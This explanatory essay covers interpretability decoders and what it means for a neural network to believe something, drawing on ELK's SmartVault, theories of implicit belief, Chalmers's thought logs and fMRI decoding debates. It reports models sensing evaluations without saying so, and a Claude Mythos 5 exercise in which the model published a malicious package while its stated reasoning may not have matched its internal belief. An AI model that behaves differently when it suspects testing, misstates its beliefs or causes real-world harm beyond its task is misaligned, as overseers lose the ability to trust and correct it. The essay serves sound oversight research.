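# Sound and Unsound Inference When Decoding the Beliefs of a Neural Network

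## Why must a decoder infer anything, and how can it go too far?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training process, rather than a programmer, determines the rules it follows by adjusting a very large number of internal settings until the outputs are good. Whatever the network has learned about the world is spread across those settings and the numbers they produce. Decoding means trying to turn those numbers into statements a person can understand, such as "the network believes this photograph shows a dog."

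An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language model's activations as the long lists of numbers that come between the words going in and the words coming out. A pattern in such a list represents Paris if it reliably accompanies inputs about Paris and later layers use it to produce suitable answers, but a person looking at the list sees only numbers.

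A decoder is any tool that takes the activations of a network (the "system") and outputs a statement about what they represent. The simplest decoder is a probe, a small classifier trained to use activations to predict one property, such as whether the input sentence is true. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is a more elaborate decoder made of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list of numbers is close to the original.

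Often the thing that people most want from a decoder is the system's beliefs. "Belief" here carries no suggestion of consciousness. A network believes something, in this sense, if it carries that content and relies on it as a fact when it produces its output. (A network can also carry contents that it does not rely on in this way, such as a model of what some other agent thinks, which makes beliefs hard to pick out.)

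Decoders are useful partly because a language model may not state all its beliefs. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in staged scenarios to see whether it will do something harmful, but a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. In one test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the NLA descriptions 16% of the time, although Claude never voiced it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use.

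A more serious case occurred in a security exercise that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was instructed to break into a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access. A configuration mistake had in fact connected it to the real internet, where it published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. How bad this was depends heavily on what the model believed. Because the model's written reasoning regularly described its targets as simulated, Anthropic at first said that it had attacked them believing this. In September 2026 the company withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about belief based on the model's own statements. Its researchers had meanwhile run an NLA on the 234 actions at which the model's text referred to a simulated environment. At 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description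 indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model's words did not match its internal state.

A decoder has good reason to be cautious when it describes what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the model's beliefs are unobservable. Researchers can check a decoder's claims about the input text by reading the text, but they can investigate the model's beliefs only indirectly, for instance through an intervention, which means changing an activation to see how the model's behaviour changes.

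### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The best-known statement of the problem predates these tools. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a network to reveal what it knows about events that its human overseers cannot see. They developed this problem, known as ELK, using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault.

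The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People judge which predicted outcomes look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI searches for the action sequence whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

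This works as long as the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks good. A sufficiently powerful search, however, may find a plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampers with the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that, partly because sophisticated plans may defeat any given set of sensors, and partly because it is dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system.

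The report suggests asking the predictor instead. If the predictor correctly predicts what the camera will show after someone has tampered with the camera, its computation must take the tampering into account, and in that sense it knows about the tampering. The report counts an answer as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows better. This last condition is most likely to hold when the model correctly predicts the consequences of an event but the answer denies that the event took place.

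To get answers in English, the developers add a decoder, called a reporter in this literature, as a second output branch on the same network. The reporter shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening, and it learns to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its training examples have to come from situations that people fully understand. For example, the developers might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious to whoever labels the footage. They hope that a reporter trained to answer these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

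Christiano and colleagues then construct a case in which the hope fails. Suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, and which lets one calculate how probable each state of affairs is given the evidence. Suppose people also reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables. The same training could then produce two quite different reporters.

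The direct translator converts everything the predictor has inferred into human terms. If the predictor has inferred that a robber swapped the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, however good the footage looks. The human simulator uses only the footage and the action sequence, and answers with what a person who saw them would conclude. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on its 2022 contest for solutions, compares the two in a pair of worlds that look identical on camera. In the first the diamond is safe, and in the second a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. Asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

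Training cannot distinguish the two reporters, because the training data contains no such pair. The reporters agree on every question that people can answer with confidence, so they get the same loss, the error score that training reduces. If the people who label the footage make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake.

Cleverer labels do not remove the difficulty either. One could have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses, and the operator exploits one while the observers check three others and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong and is penalized, but a reporter that infers as well as possible within human concepts checks all hundred weaknesses and gets it right. The second reporter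 would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands, and no training example reveals this failure.

ARC received 197 proposals in the contest, many of them for penalties meant to favour the direct translator. The distinction is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from it to develop a new way of training language models, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the whole problem, including the distinction between variables that a person can observe and those that stay hidden.

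### Beliefs that nothing in the network states

Even if training does produce a direct translator, it would have to do more than copy. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor instead has one variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever is located there. To report where the diamond is, the reporter has to search the points for the diamond and work out which human category its location falls under. The predictor never performs that last step. Still, if it places the diamond at a point between the vault's walls, it would be odd to deny that it takes the diamond to be in the vault.

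This inference is very small and safe, but others are larger. An explicit representation is content that the system holds in a form a decoder can read off without further inference. An implicit belief is content that the system doesn't hold in this form but that we can still correctly say it believes. No system with limited storage will store everything that follows from what it has recorded, so a decoder that kept to explicit representations would miss much of what the system believes.

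Some implicit beliefs follow from combining explicit contents, as in the door example below, while others depend on what is absent. Suppose a network that manages a building keeps a list of occupied rooms, and room 12 is not on it. The network may well believe that room 12 is empty, but that depends on how it uses the list. If it switches off the lights in every unlisted room, it treats the list as complete, and the missing entry amounts to a belief that the room is empty. If it first sends a guard to look, the missing entry means only that it has no information about the room. The list is the same in both cases, so a decoder that reads only the list cannot determine whether the network believes room 12 is empty.

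A decoder may also have to infer beliefs from patterns across stored entries. For example, a network that plans deliveries may store a travel time for each route, with the time for every route over one bridge twice what the distance suggests. No single entry is about the bridge, but together they look like a belief that the bridge is slow, and the network will plan as if it had one. Alternatively, the network may have no sentence-like contents, only some facts that are easier to access than others. The decoder then has to work from the more accessible facts to the less accessible ones.

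The worry about this kind of work has been called the creative interpretation challenge since February 2022. The name comes from the way people follow stories. Films rarely specify how much time has passed between two scenes, but the audience can tell from the light, the clothes and the conversation whether it was a few hours or several weeks. The plot of a film or novel includes much that the work implies but doesn't show, and a careful viewer or reader infers it correctly rather than making it up.

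A student who has skipped several chapters and has to hand in a book report also infers. The student works out what must have happened in those chapters from the ones he read and from how novels usually go, then writes it down as confidently as the rest. Some of these inferences may be right. But unlike the careful reader, who draws out what the book implies, the student is covering up a failure to read it. The skipped chapters may contradict the guess, or they may contain nothing about it, in which case the student has invented an episode.

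A decoder can go too far by reading a few easily deciphered parts of the system's state, filling in the rest from what usually goes with them, and outputting the whole as a description of what the system believes. This is overreach, which means reporting something as the system's belief when only the decoder has concluded it. A related error is confabulation, a fluent and specific statement that the activation does not support. For example, an NLA might claim that a text about a dynasty mentions a particular king when it mentions only the dynasty. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the established way of training NLAs makes their descriptions more useful for predicting what a model will do but also adds more unsupported details.

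### Why this is not human simulation

The book-report failure and the human simulator both replace the system's own view with a plausible story, but they draw on different information. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, and ignores everything else the predictor has worked out. A reporter that overreaches uses part of the predictor's view of the situation and guesses the rest.

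In the SmartVault, suppose the predictor has detected that a screen showing a picture of the room is standing in front of the camera, and that a technician is cleaning the diamond behind it. The human simulator answers that all is well, because the footage looks normal. A reporter that picks up only the screen might answer that a thief has taken the diamond, because people who put up such screens are usually thieves. No human observer would have given that answer, because none knew about the screen. The answer depends on information from inside the predictor, as an honest answer would, but it is not what the predictor believes.

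So even a test that reliably catches human simulators can fail to catch this reporter. In ARC's pair of worlds, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera, it may answer correctly both times, because it reads the hack and its guess that the diamond was stolen happens to be right. It can also do well in training, where the situations are simple and the usual story is mostly the true one. It goes wrong when a situation differs from the usual story in a part of the system's state that the reporter has not read.

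The Mythos 5 case shows how hard the distinction is to make in practice. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them to be real. The half of an NLA that writes the descriptions also starts as a copy of the model it reads. When such a decoder reports that a payment page or a database is real, it may have found that judgment in the activation. It may also have found only the page or database and inferred that it was real, as a copy of the model tends to do when it sees one on its own, and the description would be worded the same either way.

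### Four networks and one report

In a hypothetical example, four networks each track events in an office building, and a decoder examines each one. After somebody opens a door, the decoder outputs the same statement about all four networks: "The network believes that Ana opened the door."

| Network | What it stores explicitly | Where the conclusion about Ana comes in |
|---|---|---|
| A | The door was opened with a key; only Ana and Ben have keys; Ben is abroad | The network has combined the three contents and acts on "Ana opened the door" |
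| B | The same three contents | The network combines them as soon as a task needs the answer |
| C | The same three contents | The network never combines them, whatever the task |
| D | The door was opened | The decoder guesses Ana, because she usually opens this door |

Ana may have opened the door in all four cases. The decoder would then be right about the door, but not necessarily about the network. For D, an overseer would learn nothing about what D contains from a correct guess about Ana.

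The difference affects what the networks do. Suppose each must send a reminder to whoever left the door open. Network A sends one to Ana, and Network B does the same after inferring that it was her. Network C has the information to infer this but doesn't, and Network D lacks the information, so neither sends a reminder. An overseer who saw only the decoder's four identical statements would expect four reminders, but only two would be sent.

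The inference from the three stored contents is about as strong as everyday inferences get, but it isn't conclusive, because it assumes that a person who is abroad cannot turn a key in this building. None of the networks stores that assumption, so when the decoder reports on C, it has supplied the assumption as well as the reasoning. Even its report on A may draw less from A than it seems to, because a decoder can read the three contents and infer the answer, Ana, by itself without ever locating where A stores the result.

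Which networks the report is correct about depends on what counts as a belief. The decoder's reasoning is equally good for A, B and C, so the quality of the inference doesn't settle which of them the report is correct about. If a system believes only what it has already worked out, the report is correct only about A. If it also believes what it would work out when needed, the report is correct about B too. If it believes whatever follows closely from what it stores, the report is correct about all three. Theories of implicit belief disagree about which of these conditions is enough for belief.

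## When does a system believe something it does not store?

A theory of implicit belief gives a decoder a rule for which beliefs it may add to those it reads from a network. The four networks are a convenient test of such rules. A, B and C store the same three contents about the door and the keys. A has already inferred from them that Ana opened the door, B infers this when a task requires it, and C never does. D stores nothing from which it could infer this.

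Any account of belief seems to need a rule for counting beliefs that are not stored. Someone who believes that the sun has eight planets also seems to believe that it has fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it is hard to accept that anyone's mind stores each of these beliefs separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) uses this example to explain why philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations usually allow for implicit ones.

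How much a system leaves implicit depends partly on its format. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every other place on the map at once, whereas a system that stores the distances as separate sentences has to correct each one. Maps therefore contain much that sentences leave to be inferred, but they can also be too specific. A sentence can say that there are some lakes east of the mountain without saying how many, while a map has to show a definite number in definite places. If a network's state is more like a map, a decoder may need less inference to describe it, but may also report details that the network does not believe.

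### Everything that follows

The most generous rule is closure, under which a system believes everything that follows logically from what it stores. Closure follows from the standard mathematical model of belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced in 1962. The model represents an agent's beliefs as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that those beliefs do not rule out. The agent believes a statement if it is true in every world in the set. Suppose either Ana or Ben opened the door in all of these worlds, and Ben did not open it in any of them. Then Ana opened it in all of them, so the agent believes that she did, even if it has done no reasoning.

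Logicians call this result logical omniscience. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, Parikh (2007) points out the absurd consequence that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a short list of basic principles about whole numbers, would know all their theorems. Similarly, a beginner who has learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win from the opening position.

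The problem is worse when beliefs are inconsistent. If a network stores in one place that Ben is abroad and in another that he is not, no possible world fits both entries. Every statement is trivially true in all members of an empty set of worlds, so the network would count as believing everything, including that Ana opened the door and that she did not. A network trained on text by millions of people probably stores some contradictions, so a decoder that followed closure could attribute any belief to it.

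Strict closure also leaves out inferences that people make all the time. For example, the step from the three contents to the conclusion about Ana relies on the unstored assumption about people who are abroad. Most everyday inferences depend on unstated assumptions like this one, so a decoder that applies closure has to choose which assumptions to add, and logic does not determine that choice.

Uncertainty can also keep a system from believing what follows from its beliefs. Suppose a system counts as believing anything to which it gives a probability of at least 85%, and it gives each of three independent premises 90%. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The system can therefore reasonably believe every premise but not a conclusion drawn from all three, unless something else supports that conclusion. With ten such premises, the probability falls to about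 35%, so a decoder that builds long chains of inference may reach statements in which the system would have little confidence.

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, kept closure for implicit belief and gave explicit belief a weaker logic of its own. He wanted a notion of belief that suited AI knowledge bases and was easier to compute with. Explicit belief depends on situations, which, unlike possible worlds, may be incomplete or incoherent. A situation can support the truth of a statement, its falsity, neither or both. A system explicitly believes a statement if every situation that fits its stored beliefs supports the truth of that statement. It implicitly believes whatever is true in all the ordinary possible worlds that fit those situations.

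For example, suppose a network stores "Ana or Ben opened the door" and "Ben did not open the door." A situation can support both the truth and the falsity of "Ben opened the door" while containing nothing about Ana. This situation is incoherent, but it supports both stored statements without supporting "Ana opened the door," so the network does not explicitly believe that she did. The network still believes it implicitly, because possible worlds contain no contradictions, and Ana opened the door in every possible world where both stored statements are true.

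Explicit belief is simple to test when every statement is a list of alternatives joined by "or" (a single statement counts as a list of one). The system explicitly believes a new list if the new list includes every alternative on some stored list. "Ana, Ben or Carla opened the door" passes because it adds Carla to a stored list, but "Ana opened the door" fails because it doesn't include every alternative on either stored list. A computer can run this test quickly, whereas checking whether a statement follows from a large store by ordinary logic can take impractically long.

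This gives a decoder strange guidance. The network explicitly believes a statement nobody would bother to infer, one that adds an irrelevant suspect, but does not explicitly believe the one statement that would be useful. Implicit belief has all the problems of closure.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed awareness logic as an alternative in the 1980s. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* treats it as the standard framework and proposes to replace it. Awareness logic keeps possible worlds but gives each agent an awareness set, which contains the statements the agent has in view. An agent explicitly believes a statement (X*p*) if and only if it implicitly believes the statement (L*p*) and the statement is in its awareness set (A*p*).

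Suppose Network C's awareness set contains only its three stored contents. Given the assumption about people abroad, C implicitly believes that Ana opened the door. But that statement is not in the set, so C does not explicitly believe it, which seems right. Now suppose that C also represents "Ana opened the door" as one possible answer to an open question, and never works out whether it is true. If having a representation is enough for awareness, the statement enters the set and C explicitly believes it, although C still sends no reminder to Ana. One could admit only statements that C has accepted as true, but then the definition would assume the distinction it is supposed to explain.

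### What follows easily, and for whom

A more modest rule counts as believed only what follows easily from stored beliefs. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), Dennett considers a limited core library of stored beliefs with a mechanism that derives others from it. Hartry Field suggested in 1978 that people believe the obvious consequences of their core beliefs. In a version that the Stanford entry takes from Dennett's later work, a person believes anything they could swiftly derive from something they explicitly believe.

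Swiftness is a matter of degree. Going from "eight planets" to "fewer than nine" takes almost no effort, and going to "fewer than the square root of 82" takes a little more. No sharp line separates what a person implicitly believes from what they could work out but don't believe. That may not matter much, since many useful words are vague. For decoding, it matters more that the same step can be easy for one reasoner and impossible for another. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster than a person can read them, but it cannot get from "Ben is abroad" to "Ben is not in the building." The step from the three contents to Ana is obvious to a person, but Network C never makes it.

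It seems that whether a system believes something it does not store has to depend on how easily the system itself can infer it. If the standard were the decoder's ability to infer it, replacing a weak decoder with a stronger one would give the network new beliefs, even though nothing in the network had changed. What an average person finds obvious is a fixed standard, but by that standard C would believe that Ana opened the door, and an overseer would expect a reminder that C will not send.

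To say that a system believes something it does not store, we also have to specify how much computation it may use to derive it. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word, which limits how many dependent steps of reasoning it can complete. If it can write out its reasoning first, it can complete many more. The same model, with the same stored contents, may therefore reach a conclusion when it can write out its reasoning but not when it has to answer in one word. Experiments are needed to determine whether models actually draw a given conclusion.

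Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi made the dependence on the system's own abilities precise in their theory of algorithmic knowledge. An agent in this theory has some data and a procedure that takes a statement and the data, then returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent algorithmically knows the statement if the procedure returns "yes". *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) presents the theory as one of several ways to avoid logical omniscience, alongside lists of known sentences and nonstandard logics.

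In the office building, B's procedure might take the statement "Ana opened the door," list everyone with a key, cross off anyone who is away, and return "yes" if only Ana remains. C's procedure might only search the stored entries for the statement and return "don't know" if it isn't there. The two networks have the same data, but only B algorithmically knows that it was Ana. If a procedure has a time limit, the definition also distinguishes a quick answer from a considered one.

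This definition allows unreliable procedures. If Ana uses a door most often, a network that always names the most frequent user would return "yes" for Ana even on a day when Ben had opened it. The theory therefore has a separate condition of soundness, which a procedure meets only if the agent's information establishes every "yes" it returns. This condition seems too strict for belief, since people and machines can hold beliefs on poor grounds. If Network D itself judged by who usually opens the door, and acted on the answer, a decoder would be right to report that D believes Ana opened it. The report is wrong in the original example because only the decoder relies on Ana's habits.

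The definition is easiest to apply to a conventional database, whose designer can point to the code that answers queries. A trained network has no such code. Its learned parameters contain both what it knows and how it uses that knowledge. Researchers would have to find the procedure that answers queries before they could say what it returns.

### What the system is ready to do

Dispositional accounts of belief start from behaviour rather than derivations, and hold that to believe something is to be ready to act as though it is true. A person who believes that it is raining will typically agree if someone says so, show surprise if the street is dry, and rely on the rain when making plans. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, defends a related view, that to have a belief is to be disposed to use an appropriate representation rather than to store one. By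 this standard, B believes that Ana opened the door even before any task arises, and C does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of behaviour-based accounts of belief with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is inside his head. If behaviour determines what a system believes, an activation is only evidence of a belief, and researchers would have to check a decoder's report against the system's behaviour.

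A standard objection is that no belief produces a particular behaviour on its own. People who believe it is raining take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry and think that umbrellas help. Similarly, Network A sends Ana a reminder only because its task is to remind whoever left the door open. If its task were to stop people from wasting time on reminders, the same belief would lead it to send nothing. An overseer therefore needs to know something about a network's goals before inferring its beliefs from its behaviour.

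A question can also create the opinion it was meant to reveal. In an interview with Big Think, Dennett imagines someone who has had a single belief surgically inserted, that they have an older brother. When asked for the brother's name, the patient might make one up on the spot, say Alfonso, and add that he drives a taxi. Alternatively, the patient might realize that there is no brother and take the claim back. Dennett's point is that nobody could insert just one belief without something that generates many others. The example also shows that readiness to give an answer does not establish an earlier belief, since the patient was in some sense ready to say "Alfonso" before the question but had no belief about the name.

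William Lycan examined this kind of problem in his 1986 essay "Tacit Belief," and Robert Audi drew a distinction in 1994 that helps with it. In Audi's terms, a dispositional belief is one that a person already has but is not currently thinking about, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief that the person does not yet have. Most people have never considered whether there are more than 40 chairs in Paris. They would immediately say yes if asked, but on Audi's distinction they may well be forming the belief at that moment rather than recalling it.

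This distinction separates A from B. A has already stored the conclusion that Ana opened the door and can retrieve it, while B is only disposed to infer it. The difference can affect what they do. Suppose both receive a correction that Ben returned home yesterday. The next time B has to infer who opened the door, it uses the corrected entry and no longer names Ana. A may continue to name Ana unless it also revises the conclusions it drew from the old entry. Or suppose both receive a message that Ana spent the whole day at the dentist. A can detect the conflict at once, whereas B may not detect it until a task requires it to infer who opened the door.

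### Content in the way a system works

Every implicit belief so far has been based on some stored contents. Dennett described a case with no obvious stored contents. The designer of a chess program criticized a rival program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early." The rival nearly always did try to bring its queen out early, but it contained no such instruction and nothing from which one could swiftly derive it. The pattern arose from the interaction of many specific strategies. The slow bridge is similar in that it appears only as a pattern across a network's stored travel times, but a decoder can recover that pattern from those times.

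The designer's remark is useful to an opponent, who can plan for an early queen move. But a regular pattern of behaviour may not involve a belief. A river regularly flows around a hill without believing that the hill is in the way. And if every belief-like pattern of behaviour counts as a belief, whatever its cause, then the theory no longer needs stored representations and becomes a dispositional one.

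Heal (1994) describes a stricter condition for tacitly knowing a theory made up of several propositions. The person must have a separate internal element for each proposition, and these elements must help produce conclusions in a pattern that matches the logic of the theory. The evidence would come from which explicit beliefs the person keeps or loses together. The chess program appears to fail this condition, because no separate part of it corresponds to the advice about the queen.

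The same condition can help us investigate the unstated assumption in the door example. B behaves as though people who are abroad cannot open doors in the building. Suppose the part of B responsible for this also helps B infer that an absent colleague did not attend a meeting or sign for a parcel. Disabling that part would then disrupt all these inferences, which would be good evidence that B holds a general assumption about people who are abroad, even if no stored statement expresses it. But B might instead have learned a separate shortcut for each of doors, meetings and parcels, so that disabling one leaves the others intact. In that case, a decoder that reported the general assumption would have made the generalization itself.

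Robert Cummins's 1986 paper "Inexplicit Information" distinguishes several ways in which a system can have information without representing it. Some of this information comes from the step that a program has reached. If a maintenance program calls a locksmith only after finding the key box empty, then its call carries the information that the box is empty. Other information comes from the form of the representations. The rule "to multiply by ten, add a zero" works because of how people write numbers, although this isn't part of the rule.

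Information can also lie in the system's surroundings. The instruction "leave the office and turn left twice" takes a robot to the canteen only because of the building's layout. A decoder should treat these cases differently. It could in principle identify the step a program has reached and report that the program has found the box empty. But if it reports that the robot believes the canteen is north of the office, it has added information about the layout that the robot does not have. The robot would follow the same instruction in a building where it led somewhere else.

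### Chalmers's thought log

The number of implicit beliefs makes it hard in practice to keep a full record of what an AI system thinks. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) challenges researchers to build such a record, which it calls a thought log. A thought-logging system would take in facts about an AI's structure and computations, and perhaps its environment, and output a list of the AI's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. In a simple example, the log of a chess-playing system contains the goal of winning, the judgment, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

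Chalmers notes that a full log may be impossible, because a system that believes some statement *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every statement *q*. If Network A believes that Ana opened the door, it would also believe that Ana opened the door or it is raining in Lima, that Ana opened the door or seven is even, and so on. Closure implies this, and so does Levesque's logic, even for explicit belief, because each new statement only adds an alternative to a stored one. On Audi's distinction, however, A probably has only a disposition to form these beliefs, so a log of A's existing beliefs would not need to include them.

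Most of these entries would be clutter, but some could mislead. Suppose the log for Network A contained only "Ana or Carla opened the door." On the closure account, this correctly reports one of A's beliefs. A reader would naturally take it to mean that A has no belief about which of the two women opened the door, and would not expect A to send a reminder to Ana alone.

One of Chalmers's three suggestions for keeping the log finite is to include only attitudes that are active at the time. On Chalmers's account, a neural network's active judgments are in its activations, while beliefs it is not using are in its weights, the settings it learned in training. Decoders that read only activations are therefore best placed to find active judgments. Such a log would leave out nearly everything the network has learned, including beliefs that become important later. For instance, a network may have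 learned that nobody checks its work at weekends. If this belief is inactive from Monday to Friday, the log for those days will not contain it, and an overseer would have no warning of what the network might do on Saturday.

The log could instead record only the most significant attitudes. Chalmers does not say how to measure significance, and the choice of measure determines which attitudes the log omits. If significance means a large effect on the current output, the log will omit beliefs whose effects are small individually but large together. A network that assesses loan applications might hold a hundred slightly unfavourable beliefs about one neighbourhood, none of which changes a decision by itself.

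The remaining suggestion is to search the system for all attitudes that meet some criterion, such as every belief about who opened the door. This misses any attitude that nobody thinks to search for. The search may also change what it finds. If it works by asking the network questions, B will combine its three stored contents to answer, and the log will record a conclusion that B had not drawn before it was asked. If the search tool combines the contents instead, the log will record the same conclusion for C.

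Chalmers also describes a more ambitious version, reason logging, which would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial part in producing it. A reason log for A would link the three stored contents to the conclusion about Ana. A reason log for C would contain the same three contents, but no links and no conclusion.

### The verdicts on the four networks

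The accounts differ on whether a network believes Ana opened the door. The table rows that depend on logical consequence are based on the assumption that nobody who is abroad can turn a key in the building.

| Account | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Levesque's explicit belief | Yes | No | No | No |
| Awareness logic (explicit belief) | Yes | Only if the statement is in its awareness set | Only if the statement is in its awareness set | No |
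| Obvious consequence, by human standards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Obvious consequence, by the system's own standards | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithmic knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Readiness to act | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Audi's dispositional belief | Yes | No, only a disposition to believe | No | No |

The report is wrong about D under every account, even if Ana did open the door. The accounts disagree about B and C partly because people have different reasons for wanting to know what a network believes. Someone who needs to predict what a network will do has good reason to use an account on which B believes that Ana opened the door and C does not. An investigator who wants to know whether a network had enough information to identify Ana may be just as interested in C. But it would be more accurate for the investigator to say that C had the information and never combined it.

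## Was the conclusion computed by the system or by the decoder?

A decoder outputs "Ana opened the door" for both Network A and Network C, but Network A drew that conclusion itself, while the decoder drew it for Network C. One way to separate sound decoding from overreach is therefore to let the decoder translate what it finds into human terms but not add reasoning that the system has not done. This criterion is hard to apply because researchers often know only that the decoder's answer was right, which doesn't show whether the system or the decoder worked it out.

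### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists have argued about the same difficulty. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. In a typical decoding study, volunteers look at two kinds of picture, such as stripes tilted left and stripes tilted right. The researchers train a linear classifier on some of the scans to tell which kind the volunteer was looking at. The classifier multiplies each voxel's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it sorts the remaining scans better than chance, the voxels contain information about the tilt.

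Many researchers then conclude that this part of the brain represents the tilt. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this step the decoder's dictum, which holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argue that the dictum is false because a pattern can carry information that the brain does not use.

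The rationale for the dictum is that neurons may well combine signals from other neurons by something like a weighted sum, so a linear classifier can stand in for a neuron that receives the pattern. If the classifier can find the tilt in one step, perhaps the brain can too. Researchers who reason this way don't draw the same conclusion from non-linear classifiers, because a powerful enough one could extract almost any feature of the picture, whether or not the brain could use it.

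Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" as well. A classifier uses any difference between the scans that helps tell them apart, and researchers rarely know which one it used. In the primary visual cortex (V1), for example, the cells that respond to a given tilt form columns too narrow for ordinary voxels to resolve. Linear classifiers can still decode tilt from V1, perhaps because the voxels sample the columns unevenly, because of a large-scale bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or because of responses to the edges of the picture. The brain need not use any of these signals to tell one tilt from another.

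Decoding accuracy can even rank brain regions in the wrong order. Most cells in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 respond to motion at all. Yet one study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. A region can also represent information that researchers fail to decode. Single-neuron recordings show that certain patches of the macaque brain strongly represent face identity, but researchers could not decode identity from fMRI scans of the same patches.

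These results matter less to someone who only wants a prediction. Weiskopf points out in *What Decoding Can't Do* that brain activity can be a reliable sign of a mental process without being part of the mechanism that produces it. One study decoded reward processing from 30% of all voxels, spread over virtually every major division of the brain. Any of those voxels might help predict what a person is experiencing, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the function of each one is to process rewards. Finding out what a network believes likewise takes more than a reliable sign.

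Comparing decoding with behaviour helps somewhat. In one experiment, volunteers had to tell shapes apart in a scanner. Researchers could decode the category of a shape from two parts of the visual cortex. Only decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked when the volunteers answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly, which suggests that their answers depended on that area.

Ritchie and colleagues think that even this is not enough, because a region can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses but in a format the brain would first have to transform. They prefer to test decoding against psychological models of how people decide. Such models predict, for instance, that people answer slowly when the evidence lies close to the boundary between two categories. Researchers have found slower answers when brain activity lies close to a classifier's boundary.

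### Decoding binary numbers from decimal digits

A decoder can also succeed because the system uses a different code that resembles the one the researchers have in mind. Popov, Ostarek and Tenison, in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations*, showed this with a simulation in which they knew the true code. They wrote each whole number from 0 to 99,999 as five decimal digits, so 3,497 became 0, 3, 4, 9, 7, and also as 17 binary digits. The decimal digits stood for the features that researchers use to describe a stimulus, and the binary digits stood for activity in 17 voxels.

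They fitted linear regressions on 90% of the numbers to predict each binary digit from the five decimal digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, they compared the predicted binary pattern with the true patterns of all 10,000. A score of 1 meant that the number's own pattern was the closest match, and 0.9 meant that 1,000 other patterns were closer. Random guessing would average about 0.5. The regressions averaged 0.7, which is far beyond what chance could produce across so many numbers.

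Decoding partly succeeds because some binary digits are easy to predict from the decimal digits. The highest binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so the first decimal digit nearly always determines it. The lowest binary digit depends on whether the last decimal digit is odd, which a weighted sum of digits predicts poorly. The two codes correspond well enough for decoding to partly work, but binary patterns contain no decimal digits. Decoding was perfect when the researchers tried codes that differed only in using a letter in place of each decimal digit. They recommend comparing several rival codes and checking how far the best one falls short of the accuracy that noise in the data would allow.

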